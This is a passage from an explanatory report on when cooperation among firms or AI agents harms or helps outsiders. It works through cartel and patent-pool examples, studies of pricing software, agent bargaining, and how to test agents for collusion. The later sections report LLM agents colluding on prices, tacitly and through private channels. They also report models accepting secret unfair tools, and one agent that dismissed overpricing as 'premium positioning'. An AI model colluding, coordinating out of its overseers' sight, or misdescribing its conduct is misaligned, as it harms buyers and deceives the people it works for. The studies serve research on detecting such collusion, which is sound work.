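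Total surplus also gives a dollar of profit the same weight as a dollar for a household. Someone who thinks a household's dollar should count for more than about one and a half times a dollar of profit would reject the shared depot. Giving households extra weight would not change the verdict on the hauliers or the ordinary oil cartel, because total and consumer surplus give the same result in those cases. The choice of measure matters most when insiders gain at least as much as outsiders lose.

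Canada long applied something close to a total-surplus test to mergers. Under its "efficiencies defence", the Competition Tribunal could not act against a merger if the gains in efficiency exceeded the harm to competition. Regulators in the United States and Europe took efficiencies into account more narrowly, for example when lower marginal costs would make the merged company a stronger competitor. According to the law firm Goodmans' briefing *Government of Canada Announces Changes to the Competition Act*, Canada's Competition Bureau had sought repeal for years because the defence allowed mergers that hurt Canadians. *An Act to amend the Competition Act (efficiencies defence)* was a House of Commons bill to repeal it. Parliament abolished the defence in December 2023.

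A national total also depends on whose profits it counts. If foreign shareholders owned the two oil companies that share the depot, the gain of 234 would go abroad, and the country's residents would be 158 worse off. An assessment that lists the changes for insiders and outsiders separately, and identifies the insiders, lets readers judge the total effect by their own standards.

### Common errors

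Investigators may use the cost of production as the baseline because they can often estimate it. It happens to be the right baseline for the oil sellers, but it is wrong for the hauliers, whose customers would have paid 73.33, not the production cost of 20, if the hauliers had acted alone. Using 20 would turn those customers' gain of 444 into a loss of 2,400.

Comparing with last year's price can also be misleading. If crude oil becomes more expensive and the cost of a drum rises from 20 to 30, competing sellers would charge 30 and a cartel would charge 65. Under the cartel, households pay 45 more than last year, but they would have paid 10 of that without it.

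The sellers may also compete less than the simple model assumes. If many households never compare prices, the two companies might charge 40 without cooperating. Cooperating to charge 60 would then cost buyers 1,000 a week, less than half of the 2,400 in the first calculation.

**Forgetting some of the outsiders.** An investigator who multiplies the price increase by the cartel's sales gets 40 × 40 = 1,600 and misses a third of the buyers' loss. The other 800 was lost by households that turned their heating down or switched to something they liked less, and there are no invoices for what they didn't buy. Customers of other companies may lose too, because a rival outside the cartel can raise its price once the cartel has raised its own.

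Outsiders can include people who buy nothing. Suppose burning a drum of oil does $25 of damage to other people's health. By selling 40 fewer drums, the cartel prevents $1,000 of damage, and the overall result changes from −$800 to +$200. Households still lose $2,400, and a fuel tax could reduce the smoke just as much while leaving the money with the public. The hauliers' lower price puts more pallets on the road, and the extra exhaust fumes would reduce the gain from their cooperation.

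**Treating people who are on both sides as if they were on one.** Some of the town's households may own shares in the oil companies. If they own a quarter of the shares, they get back 400 of the 1,600, and their loss falls to 2,000. Even if the households owned both companies outright, the cartel would leave them 800 worse off, because the profit doesn't make up for the surplus lost on oil they no longer buy. Households also don't usually own shares in proportion to the oil they buy. A household that owns many shares and heats with wood gains from the cartel at its neighbours' expense.

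### What cartels have cost their customers

An overcharge is the difference between a cartel's price and the price buyers would otherwise have paid, usually given as a percentage of the latter. For *Cartel overcharges*, the economist John Connor collected 2,041 estimates from more than 700 studies and court decisions. They all concern hard-core cartels, whose members explicitly agree to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers. The median overcharge is 23%. The mean is higher, at least 49%, because some cartels raised prices far more than the rest. In 6% of cases there was no overcharge. Overcharges were highest between 1891 and 1945 and have tended to fall since.

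The estimates come from different methods and sources of uneven quality. A statistical correction for these problems lowers the mean overcharge to about 15.5% and the median to 16%. Both are still higher than the 10% that many penalty guidelines presume, a figure noted by the American Antitrust Institute.

The invented oil cartel, which triples the price, is therefore extreme. If the same two sellers raised their price by the median 23%, from 20 to 24.60, they would gain about 347 and buyers would lose about 357. Only 11 would be lost altogether. This loss grows with the square of the price rise, so it is tiny when the rise is modest. In this market, a cartel with a typical price rise would almost entirely transfer surplus from buyers to sellers. Judged by total surplus alone, it would look almost harmless, although it takes more than a tenth of the buyers' surplus.

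Connor's figures cover only detected or suspected cartels. Convicted cartels raised prices 19% more effectively than unpunished ones, so undetected ones may do less damage. The figures also come from explicit agreements, so they are a poor guide to how much agents would charge if they colluded without one.

### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Software that learns to set prices became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied its effect on stations' margins, roughly the price a station charges for fuel minus the price it pays.

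No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers had to infer it. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in a shorter article, also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They looked for sudden changes in four measures: how often a station changed its prices, how fast it reacted to competitors, how strongly it responded to crude oil prices, and how strongly it responded to local weather. If at least two of these changed within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About a fifth of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

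Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins. The researchers therefore predicted whether a station would adopt from the share of its brand's stations that had done so. This assumes that brand headquarters often encourage or subsidise new technology for reasons unrelated to conditions at one station. By this method, adoption raised margins by about 15% on average.

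Assad and colleagues found that margins increased only at stations with local competitors. If the software had raised margins only by forecasting demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software. Clark and Ershov put that rise at almost 40% compared with markets where no station had adopted it. MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, gave the figure as 30% in its summary of a talk by Ershov, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

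A station's margin is only a small part of the pump price, so the price drivers paid rose by far less than 40%. Most people buy nearly as much petrol when the price rises by a few cents, so the higher margins were probably close to a pure transfer from drivers to stations, though the study did not estimate drivers' losses. Clark and Ershov add that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the stations or the software companies.

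The German market has changed since then. By early 2026, stations were changing their prices more than 20 times a day. Since 1 April 2026, the law has allowed them to raise prices only once a day, at noon, though they can cut them at any time. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) found that margins on petrol rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre after the change, while margins on diesel showed no clear effect. The increase shrank over time. The study compared the weeks just before and after the rule took effect, during an energy crisis, so part of the rise may have had other causes. Whatever the cause, estimating what pricing software costs German drivers today requires a newer baseline than 2017.

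### Rents set by software

Many American landlords use software that recommends a rent for each apartment. It can help a landlord respond to the market, but it can also lead landlords to charge rents that benefit them as a group. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, tried to separate the two effects, using rents and occupancy for apartment buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings used such software. Most of these used YieldStar or LRO, both of which RealPage had owned since December 2017.

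They first compared buildings with and without the software in the same part of the market. In the recession of 2008 to 2010, landlords with the software charged lower rents and filled more of their flats than landlords without it. Coordination would have pushed rents up, so this is good evidence that the software made rents more responsive to demand. In the recovery, the same landlords charged more and had more empty flats than the others. That pattern fits both coordination and responsive pricing, because a landlord who responds quickly also raises rents when demand is strong.

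Calder-Wang and Kim then compared neighbourhoods. Where more buildings used the same product, its users charged higher rents and had more vacancies. Faster responses alone would have moved rents and occupancy in the same direction. Nearby use of the other product made no clear difference. But higher costs in some neighbourhoods could also have raised both rents and vacancies, so they then estimated how tenants in ten cities choose between flats.

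By their estimates, a building that raises its rent by 1% on its own loses about 3.3% of its tenants. If all the buildings in the data raise their rents by 1%, they lose only about 1.3%. Landlords who set rents jointly would therefore charge more than landlords who each maximise their own profit. For the years before RealPage owned both products, the observed rents fit joint profit maximisation among users of the same product better than competition. There was no clear sign of coordination between users of different products. For 2018 and 2019, the test could not clearly distinguish full coordination among all of RealPage's users from competition.

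In 2019, the difference between joint and separate pricing was about $25 per flat per month. That is 1.7% of $1,431, the average rent for the ten cities in Calder-Wang and Kim's slides, and far below the typical overcharge of a known cartel. The difference would be $53 if all of RealPage's customers priced jointly, but the evidence for 2018 and 2019 does not establish that they did. The software covers about 4.2 million flats, so $25 per flat comes to $105 million a month. Calder-Wang and Kim put the yearly total at $1.5 billion, but $105 million a month is about $1.26 billion a year.

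When landlords with the software raise their rents, nearby landlords without it can charge more too. This total leaves out those nearby landlords' tenants, so Calder-Wang and Kim regard it as a likely lower bound.

More responsive pricing does not always help tenants either. In Seattle in 2009, it lowered rents by more than coordination raised them. By 2019, both raised rents. Filling flats that would otherwise stand empty increases total surplus, but a tenant looking for a home in a boom may still prefer landlords to react more slowly.

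The results are also sensitive to the demand estimates. *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (CEA, 2024), from the White House Council of Economic Advisers, likewise estimates only the effect of coordination, not the software's overall effect on rents. It uses figures from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study, in which a building lost 4.8% of its tenants if it alone raised rent by 1%, and all the buildings together lost 1.9% if they all did. The newer figures suggest that tenants are less sensitive to rent, so the White House's estimate is out of date.

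Economists still disagree about the right baseline. Landlords who learn more about the market through shared software may charge different rents even if each pursues only its own profit. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary paper by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), proposes a way to distinguish rents that better information could explain from rents that would require landlords to punish each other for undercutting. With that baseline, some of what looks like coordination could turn out to be an effect of information.

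Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over*, go further and argue that sharing information can make landlords compete harder. In their model, a landlord who lets a flat today gives up the chance to let it for more later, and a full building has no room for tenants leaving a more expensive one. When most flats are occupied, landlords can therefore win few tenants from each other and would gain little from colluding. Average occupancy in Calder-Wang and Kim's ten cities was about 95%, which could help explain why their estimate is so small.

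Calder-Wang and Kim's model treats each year's rents separately. It allows costs to rise as a building fills, but it does not fully capture the value of keeping a flat free for a later tenant. They think this matters less for year-long leases than for hotel rooms or airline seats. Froeb and colleagues simulated a market, so their results show how capacity limits could shrink the gains from collusion, but not how much tenants in these cities paid.

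## Conditions under which insiders' cooperation also helps outsiders

Most cooperation between agents is ordinary trade, which both sides enter because they expect to gain. A similar argument can be made for people outside the deal. A factory's neighbours often put up with its smoke because finding everyone affected, negotiating with them and enforcing an agreement would cost more than the agreement is worth. Ronald Coase argued that if these transaction costs were low enough, the factory and its neighbours would reach a deal that left both better off, without any regulation. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, argues at length that AI agents could make these costs very low. On this optimistic view, everyone affected by a deal could send an agent to negotiate it, so there would be no outsiders left to harm.

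People with no agent may also gain from this cooperation, depending on what the insiders sell, what they create together and how much competition they face. Each of these ways to gain depends on a condition that may not hold.

### Everyone affected takes part

Suppose a seller would accept $10 for a lamp and a buyer would pay up to $30. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the price only determines how they split the $20 gain. The sale has no outsiders if it affects nobody else.

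Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested such trade with real goods. Sixty-nine Anthropic employees each received $100 and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then haggled with each other and, without human approval, struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Forty-six percent of participants said they would pay for such a service.

Anthropic also ran three copies of the market in which no goods changed hands. In two of them, it randomly assigned each person's agent to run on either Claude Opus 4.5, then its frontier model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The median price was only $12. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference.

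People with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not seem to notice the disadvantage. They rated their deals as fair as Opus users rated theirs, and of the 28 people who had Haiku in one of these markets and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

A seller whose agent gets $12 for a lamp when a better agent would have got $15 has still gained, so an uneven split is a different problem from harm to outsiders. But a deal benefits the principals only if their agents know what they want. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. He and the other participants were colleagues who had volunteered and were spending the company's money. Companies negotiating with strangers may be much less gentle.

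Having an agent in a negotiation protects a principal only if that agent can block the deal. Suppose three companies' agents have $300 to divide, and any two of them can decide the split. Two agents can take $150 each and leave the third company with nothing. If all three had to agree, the third company's agent could block that split, but any of the agents could also refuse to agree until it got more.

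Even a fair trade between two agents can leave a cost to others, like the smoke from heating oil.

### The insiders' products are complements

The hauliers' cooperation lowers the price because each sells half of a route that customers need whole. Patents often work the same way. A phone maker may need licences from many patent owners, and an owner that sets its fee alone ignores the sales that the others lose because of its fee. In a patent pool, the owners license their patents as a package. Owners of patents essential to a technical standard often form a pool so that anyone who builds to the standard can get the licences together.

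A pool of patents that can replace each other would work like the oil cartel. *Efficient Patent Pools* (Lerner and Tirole, 2004) shows that requiring members to stay free to license their patents separately makes a difference if and only if the pool would otherwise reduce welfare. This rule can therefore be applied without knowing which kind of pool one is dealing with, which can be hard to tell.

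In the two invented markets, the freedom to sell alone undermines the harmful arrangement but not the useful one. Suppose the oil sellers set up a joint sales office that charges 60, but each may also sell alone. Either can offer oil at 59 and take every customer, so the office cannot keep its price up. Now suppose the hauliers sell the whole route for 60 and each may also sell its half alone. A haulier acting alone would want to charge more than 30, so the two halves bought separately would cost more than the package, and nobody would buy them.

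The rule works only if members use their freedom to sell independently. Two oil sellers that meet every week can refrain from undercutting their joint office for the same reason they would keep up any other high price, and the critical discount factor is again 0.5. The rule therefore protects buyers less when the members' agents deal with each other often. Still, a pool's voluntary adoption of the rule is some evidence that its patents are complementary. Lerner, Strojwas and Tirole (2005), in *The Design of Patent Pools*, examined the terms of 63 pools and found that pools of complementary patents were more likely to let members license independently.

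*Economics of Patent Pools When Some (But Not All) Patents Are Essential* models products built from overlapping sets of components. In the model, pools of patents that every product needs leave nobody worse off, but pools that include patents only some products need can reduce welfare, even if any two patents in the pool are complements. One danger is that a manufacturer that has already paid for a patent as part of a package has little reason to pay for a rival technology. A patent can also stop being essential when alternatives appear. According to the law firm O'Melveny, European rules may then require a pool to offer a cheaper licence without that patent, so that the pool does not shut out the alternatives.

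Whether a patent pool helps outsiders can also depend on its members' other businesses. Gallini (2015) warns that the case for pooling complementary patents may fail when members have a stake in products that compete with the one made under the pool's licences, because high fees can then send buyers to the members' own products. Reisinger and Tarantino (2019), in *Patent pools, vertical integration, and downstream competition*, find that a pool's effect depends on whether any of the competing manufacturers belongs to the same company as a patent owner.

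### Harm from companies that are not rivals

Cooperation can also be harmful between companies that don't compete with each other in any market. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) gives the example of an online shopping platform and its sellers, which harm buyers without coordinating, even though the buyers have an AI agent that chooses products for them.

The agent in this simulation is biased towards products that are near the top of the list, have a badge or have persuasive descriptions. The platform decides whether to rank products by quality or by how much the sellers pay. The six sellers decide how much to pay and how much to embellish their descriptions. The platform and sellers learn by trial and error over 20,000 rounds. Prices are fixed, so buyers lose by getting worse products.

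Compared with a market with honest descriptions and ranking by quality, consumer surplus fell by 37% when the platform and the sellers both learned, and by 27% when only the platform learned. When only the sellers learned and the platform kept ranking by quality, consumer surplus rose by almost 10%, because sellers of better products earned more per sale and could spend more on promoting them. In another test with fixed ranking rules, the sellers' tactics hurt buyers only when the ranking ignored quality altogether.

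Reciprocity plays no part in this. The platform and the sellers do not watch or punish each other, and neither has a reason to cheat. Exploiting the agent's biases is profitable for each seller individually, but the sellers' profits fall once they all do it, while the platform gains modestly. The term "collusion" fits poorly because nobody is cooperating, but someone who looked only for reciprocity would miss the harm.

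The size of the harm depends on how biased the agent is. Affonso assumed that the agent gives far more weight to a place near the top of the list than to differences in quality and price. The assumption comes from tests in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose products from the top half of the page 77% of the time, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved similarly. Those models date from 2025, and newer shopping agents may be less biased. With an unbiased agent, the extra harm from the platform and the sellers learning together almost disappeared.

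### The insiders create something that spills over

Companies may also cooperate to create something new. A company that pays for research into cheaper production usually can't keep the whole benefit, because its rivals copy some of what it learns. This is called a spillover. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) works out how large the spillover must be for joint research decisions to benefit buyers.

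In their model, two companies first choose how much research to do and then how much to sell. The first company's cost per unit is

A − x₁ − βx₂.

A is the cost without research, x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of research the two companies do, and β is the spillover, a number between 0 and 1. If β is 0.8, research that cuts the second company's cost by $1 also cuts the first company's cost by 80 cents. Doing an amount x of research costs γx²/2, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

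If the companies sell Q units in total, the market price is a − bQ. The first company then sells

q₁ = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂]/3b.

The term with x₂ gives the effect of the rival's research. That research lowers the rival's cost, which reduces the first company's sales, but it also lowers the first company's own cost, which increases them. A dollar off the first company's own cost affects its sales twice as much as a dollar off the rival's, so the two effects cancel when β is 0.5.

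Above 0.5, each company's research helps the other. A company that decides alone ignores this benefit and does too little research, much as a haulier that sets its price alone ignores the other haulier's lost sales. Deciding jointly therefore leads to more research and lower prices. Below 0.5, research mainly takes customers from the rival, so companies that decide jointly do less of it.

Suppose the oil market has the same demand and cost as before (a = 100, b = 1 and A = 20), and let γ be 5. The companies now choose how much to sell instead of what to charge, so the price stays above cost even when they compete.

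| Weekly result | Spillover of 0.2 | Spillover of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Price if each company decides everything alone | 41.00 | 41.00 |
| Price if they decide only on research together | 43.02 | 37.69 |
| Change for the two companies | +30 | +33 |
| Change for buyers | −117 | +201 |

The companies gain about the same amount in both cases, so their profits reveal nothing about what happens to buyers.

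The benefit to buyers also depends on the companies continuing to compete for sales. If the companies in the right-hand column also decide together how much to sell, they do even more research, but the price rises to 52.27 and buyers are 601 worse off than if the companies had not cooperated at all.

In an erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected their ranking for small spillovers, where companies do the most research if they don't cooperate at all. They also say that general research probably spills over more than work on a specific product, and that partners that share a laboratory can bring the spillover between them close to 1.

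Legal cooperation on one matter can also lead to higher prices elsewhere. In *Spillovers from legal cooperation to non-competitive prices*, Hinloopen, Martin and colleagues (2024) had people set prices in two markets, one after the other, against the same opponent. When pairs could make a binding price agreement in the first market, the share of market prices above the competitive level in the second rose from 40% to 63%. Pairs could not discuss prices in the second market and met only once.

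The increase disappeared when people faced a new opponent in the second market or when agreements were not binding. There was also no clear overall effect in groups of three or in pairs that played repeatedly. The effect was strong among people who cared about others' earnings and absent among those who cared almost only about their own, so a program that pursues only profit may not behave this way. But Hinloopen and colleagues also cite evidence from real industries that research joint ventures can lead to price collusion.

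### Competition with other groups

Insiders may keep everything they gain unless competition from other groups that are about as efficient forces them to share it. Suppose the two oil sellers with the shared depot act as one group, with a cost of 19 a drum, while every other seller in town pays 20. The two can charge just under 20, take all the customers and keep nearly the whole saving. If another group opens a depot and also cuts its cost to 19, competition brings the price down to 19 and buyers receive the saving.

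A group with no rivals passes on less of its savings. With this town's demand, a single seller that pays 20 a drum charges 60. If its cost falls to 19, it charges 59.50, so buyers get half of the saving on each drum. If its rent falls instead, it still charges 60, because rent does not depend on how much it sells. In its 2026 guidelines on technology licences, the European Commission similarly expects savings on costs that vary with output to reach consumers more often than savings on fixed costs, especially when the companies have little power over the market.

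Competing groups can also reciprocate with each other, which gives the town a cartel whose members are groups.

### Outsiders can respond

High prices attract newcomers. If a company in the next town could deliver oil for 30 a drum, the two sellers could not charge much more than 30 for long. But this threat is weaker when the sellers' agents can change prices quickly. A newcomer has to buy lorries and find customers, while the agents can cut the price on the day it arrives and raise it again when it leaves. A newcomer that expects this may stay away, or it may join the cartel, since sellers that reprice every day can also collude with a third.

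Households can also buy less oil and heat with wood or electricity. The cartel has already allowed for this by stopping at 60, because a higher price would drive away too many customers. The fact that buyers are switching therefore does not show that the price is competitive. Large buyers have other tactics against a cartel, but a single household can do little except buy less.

### Bargaining by AI agents

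Krier proposes to strengthen such households' response by giving everyone a personal agent that constantly bargains for them according to their preferences. The agent of a family with an asthmatic child would set a high price for diesel lorries to use their street, and a delivery company's agent would work out whether to pay or take another route. If a factory planned to emit more, the agents of 10,000 residents would form a coalition almost instantly and name a collective price. In a programme thesis for ARIA, a British public agency that funds research, Obadia (2026) also envisages agents that cheaply negotiate and verify agreements for the people they represent.

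The oil cartel costs households 2,400 a week and earns the sellers only 1,600, so both sides could gain from a deal. If the households' agents paid the sellers 2,000 a week to charge 20 a drum, each side would be 400 better off. But the households would be paying for a price that competition would have given them for nothing. If they had a legal right to the competitive price, the sellers would have to pay them at least 2,400 a week to give it up, which is more than the cartel would earn. The price is 20 in both cases, but the law determines whether households have to pay the sellers to get it. Krier accepts that bargaining cannot settle who starts with which right, and leaves this to existing law and democratic politics.

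**Dispersed victims.** If the town has 2,000 households, the cartel costs each of them an average of $1.20 a week. Each would get the lower price whether or not it paid its share of the $2,000, so an agent that serves only its own household would let the others pay. Making negotiation easier does not remove this incentive. The sellers could remove it by offering the low price only to households that pay, but nobody can limit clean air to the neighbours who contribute.

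When a deal needs everyone's agreement, each person can also hold out for more. Krier proposes that homeowners facing a developer each privately enter the lowest sum they would accept. Software then makes one offer for the whole group, and everyone gets the same payment. The owner whose figure sets the price can gain by overstating it, although Krier argues that nobody can. If three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, everyone's payment has to be at least $30,000. If the third owner claims $40,000 and the developer agrees, all three get $40,000.

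Krier also suggests taxing owners on the value they claim, and making a coalition that blocks a building compensate the people whose rents the building would have lowered. Both remedies could work, but only if a public authority can impose them on people who would rather not join.

Lower transaction costs also help people who want to collude. Agents for two oil sellers can form a cartel as quickly as agents for 2,000 households can form a coalition, and the sellers have far less to settle.

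Krier suggests public vouchers so that everyone can afford an agent, and expects users to abandon agents that serve them badly. Project Deal casts doubt on that expectation, because people with the weaker model did not notice that they were getting worse prices. Even a good agent can't make up for poverty. In Krier's example, a poor farmer sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because the farmer needs cash now. Agents also can't ask people who are not yet born what they would accept.

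Copyright offers an early view of who gets to bargain. In *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, Jurcys and Fenwick (2026) report about 280 licensing deals between rights holders and AI companies by April 2026. One of them, between OpenAI and the publisher News Corp, was reportedly worth more than $250 million. They cite critics who fear that the present rules do little for individual creators. Jurcys and Fenwick propose AI agents that would negotiate for creators, but want them to work under legal and institutional supervision because they expect the agents to miscoordinate, come into conflict and collude.

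Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, are more cautious than Krier about agents making bargaining easier. They think agents will help most where companies profit from customers' mistakes, such as choosing the wrong phone contract. But if every job seeker's agent sends out tailored applications in bulk, employers struggle to find the right candidate, and each applicant makes the problem worse for the others. Online platforms may supply shoppers with agents that steer them towards the platform's preferred products, and may restrict the agents that shoppers bring themselves. Companies that know more about each buyer can charge each a different price, which can make the market more efficient while leaving some buyers worse off. Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether agents will raise welfare or merely redistribute income.

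Bargaining by agents therefore looks most promising where the people affected are few, easy to identify, and already have a legal right that others must buy from them. Residents who can charge lorries for access to their street come close to meeting these conditions, but a cartel's customers do not unless the law already gives them rights against the cartel.

### Cooperation that the law permits

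European Union competition law allows companies to make an agreement that restricts competition if the agreement meets four conditions. It must make them more efficient, include only the restrictions needed for those gains, pass on enough of the gains to consumers to outweigh the harm, and leave substantial competition in place.

New European rules on technology licences took effect on 1 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Technology licensing agreements* (2026). The accompanying guidelines discuss companies that negotiate as a group for licences they all need. Negotiating together saves time and lets the companies pool what they know about the patents. But the group could also shut competitors out of the technology, or force fees down so far that inventors have less reason to invest.

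The European Commission considers these dangers small in most cases if the group's members account for no more than 15% of demand for the technology and no more than 15% of sales in their own markets. It is also less concerned if any company that meets objective criteria can join the group and the patent owner can refuse to deal with the group. A group is less likely to count as an illegal buyer cartel if it tells the patent owner who its members are and that it is negotiating for them. Agents that tacitly settled on the same low offer would not give the patent owner this information.

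The fact that cooperation is legal is weak evidence that it benefits outsiders, because governments also permit cooperation for reasons that have little to do with the people it affects. Hinloopen and colleagues note that American law lets companies fix export prices as long as competition within the United States does not suffer, which leaves foreign buyers to bear the cost. Many countries let publishers and booksellers fix book prices in the hope that they will compete in other ways. In 2022, European authorities relaxed enforcement so that companies could cooperate to deal with disruption from Russia's war against Ukraine.

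### Checklist

| Condition | Signs that it has failed |
|---|---|
| Everyone affected takes part | Someone who bears a cost had no agent in the deal, or had one that could not refuse |
| The insiders' products are complements | Buyers use one product in place of the other, an insider also sells a competing product, or the insiders profit from buyers' mistakes |
| The insiders create something that spills over | They do less research than before, or also decide together on prices or sales |
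| Other groups force the insiders to pass gains on | The insiders' costs fall but their prices do not, or rival groups stop undercutting each other |
| Outsiders can respond | Newcomers leave after short price wars, buyers can switch only to things they like much less, or victims have to pay to stop the harm |

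## Testing whether AI agents cooperate at outsiders' expense

To find out whether a pricing agent will collude, someone has to put it in a market where collusion is profitable and record what happens. Calculating whether the agent would profit from colluding doesn't show whether it would do so, and asking the agent doesn't help much either. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, whether it would lead a seller into collusion, and it replied that it would not, because many places treat collusion as illegal and unethical. Yet in their simulated market, agents running on GPT-4 kept prices well above the competitive level.

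### Building a test

The heating-oil market can serve as a test. Each simulated week, two agents set their prices, a program calculates how much each company sells, and both agents see the result. Because the tester writes the demand formula, the tester knows from the start that the competitive price is $20 a drum and the cartel price is $60.

Each agent should first set prices as the only seller. Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 for their main experiment because it did best in a trial of this kind. A single seller earns the most at a price of 60. If an agent can't find roughly that price, its prices against a rival will be hard to interpret, because bad pricing can look like collusion. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses, once watched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 price Coke well above what its competitors charged and keep the price up after sales had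 stopped. The agent called this "premium positioning", according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

The tester also has to give the agents a goal. Maximising long-run profit is a sensible starting point because most companies want that, but small changes in wording can change the result a lot. A company should therefore test the exact instructions it plans to use, some paraphrases of them, and a version that requires the agent to obey competition law.

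In some runs the agents should be able to exchange messages, which lets the tester catch an explicit agreement. In others they should see only each other's prices, so any collusion is tacit.

The mix of models also matters, because similar agents can probably agree on a price more easily. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most earlier studies used identical or nearly identical agents in very simplified markets. In its own model, collusion is harder to sustain when agents differ in patience, because the less patient one has a stronger incentive to cheat. A test with copies of one model may therefore overstate the risk of collusion in a market where every company uses a different agent, though it would be more realistic for a market where they all use the same one.

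Finally, the tester has to measure what buyers lose. Counting agreements is a poor substitute, because agents can agree on a price and then cheat, or match each other's prices after refusing to agree. In the oil market, consumer surplus at a price of p is (100 − p)²/2, compared with 3,200 at the competitive price. If the agents settle at 30, buyers lose 750 a week. When prices vary, the tester should average the weekly losses rather than calculate the loss from the average price. If the price alternates between 20 and 60, buyers lose 1,200 a week on average, but a calculation from the average price of 40 would give 1,400.

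An agent that refused all cooperation would do well on this test but be useless to the hauliers. So the tester should also test the same agents, with the same instructions, in the hauliers' market, where customers gain 444 a week if the agents cooperate. A good agent would keep the price near 20 in the oil market and bring the combined price down to about 60 in the hauliers' market.

### Two sellers that see only each other's prices

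In Fish and colleagues' main experiment, two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Their products were similar but not identical, so the more expensive seller still kept some customers. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit. It could leave notes for itself but could not exchange messages with the other agent. The agents didn't know the demand formula, or that the competitor was also a computer program. Their instructions made long-run profit the top priority and did not mention collusion, retaliation or price wars.

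Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. The first added that the agent should not undermine profitability. The second added a reminder that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. A company's lawyer would probably have approved either version. Over the last 50 rounds, prices were above the competitive level with both versions, but much higher with the first. Total profits with the first version were close to what a monopolist owning both companies would earn, and in some runs the agents charged more than the monopolist would.

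The study reports prices and profits, but its demand formula also gives the buyers' loss.

| Per round | Competitive prices | Monopoly prices | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of each product | 1.47 | 1.92 | +0.45 |
| Profit of both companies | 44.6 | 67.5 | +22.9 |
| Consumer surplus | 71.5 | 32.7 | −38.8 |

At monopoly prices, buyers lose more than half of their surplus, and the companies gain only about 60% of what buyers lose. Agents given the first version of the instructions came close to this result without communicating with each other.

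These runs date from December 2023 and January 2024, and newer models have since replaced GPT-4. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report that the findings hold for GPT-5.2 set to reason at length, though it is also no longer OpenAI's newest model. The findings also held with random noise in the market, unequal demand for the two products, and rivals that used different pricing algorithms. Fish and colleagues found similar behaviour among bidders in auctions, where low bids hurt the seller. They attribute the high prices partly to the agents' efforts to avoid price wars.

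The market in these experiments had a fixed set of sellers and a demand formula that never changed, and customers could not bargain. The result shows that ordinary instructions can be enough to produce tacit collusion, but the size of the price increase may be quite different in a real market.

### A private channel and a public listings board

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three to eight agents sold goods that each had bought at the same wholesale price of 10, with each agent trying to maximise its own profit. When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they started to collude almost at once. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

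Anthropic then removed every direct channel of communication between the agents. The agents could still see a public board that listed everyone's prices, and they used it to match each other to the penny.

The price floors are clear evidence of collusion, but the price matching is harder to interpret. Competing sellers with the same costs also charge the same price, about 10 in this market, while a cartel charges a higher one. Anthropic describes the matching as collusion but does not report the prices, the number of runs or how much buyers lost. It also does not say whether eight agents found it harder to agree than three, which would be useful to know because human groups cooperate less as they grow.

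Anthropic attributes the collusion partly to copies of a model tending to act alike. Acting alike doesn't always help them cooperate. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which greatly reduced their earnings. Identical agents may therefore keep prices high in one test and start a price war in another. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude.

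### Offering agents an unfair advantage

The agents in Anthropic's game received their private channel without asking for it. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested whether agents would choose to acquire one. The study offered twelve models two secret tools in two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and say what they are, and the next player can challenge the claim. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans the river.

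One tool was a private message channel for two players. The other gave the two partners secret strategic advice, such as never to challenge each other. In the basic version, the offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the others. An agent that accepted had to name a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner agreed too. Refusing carried no stated penalty.

Ten of the twelve models accepted each tool at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. Zeng and Rudzicz then reworded the offer. The table gives acceptance rates for five of the models, first for the private channel and then for the secret advice.

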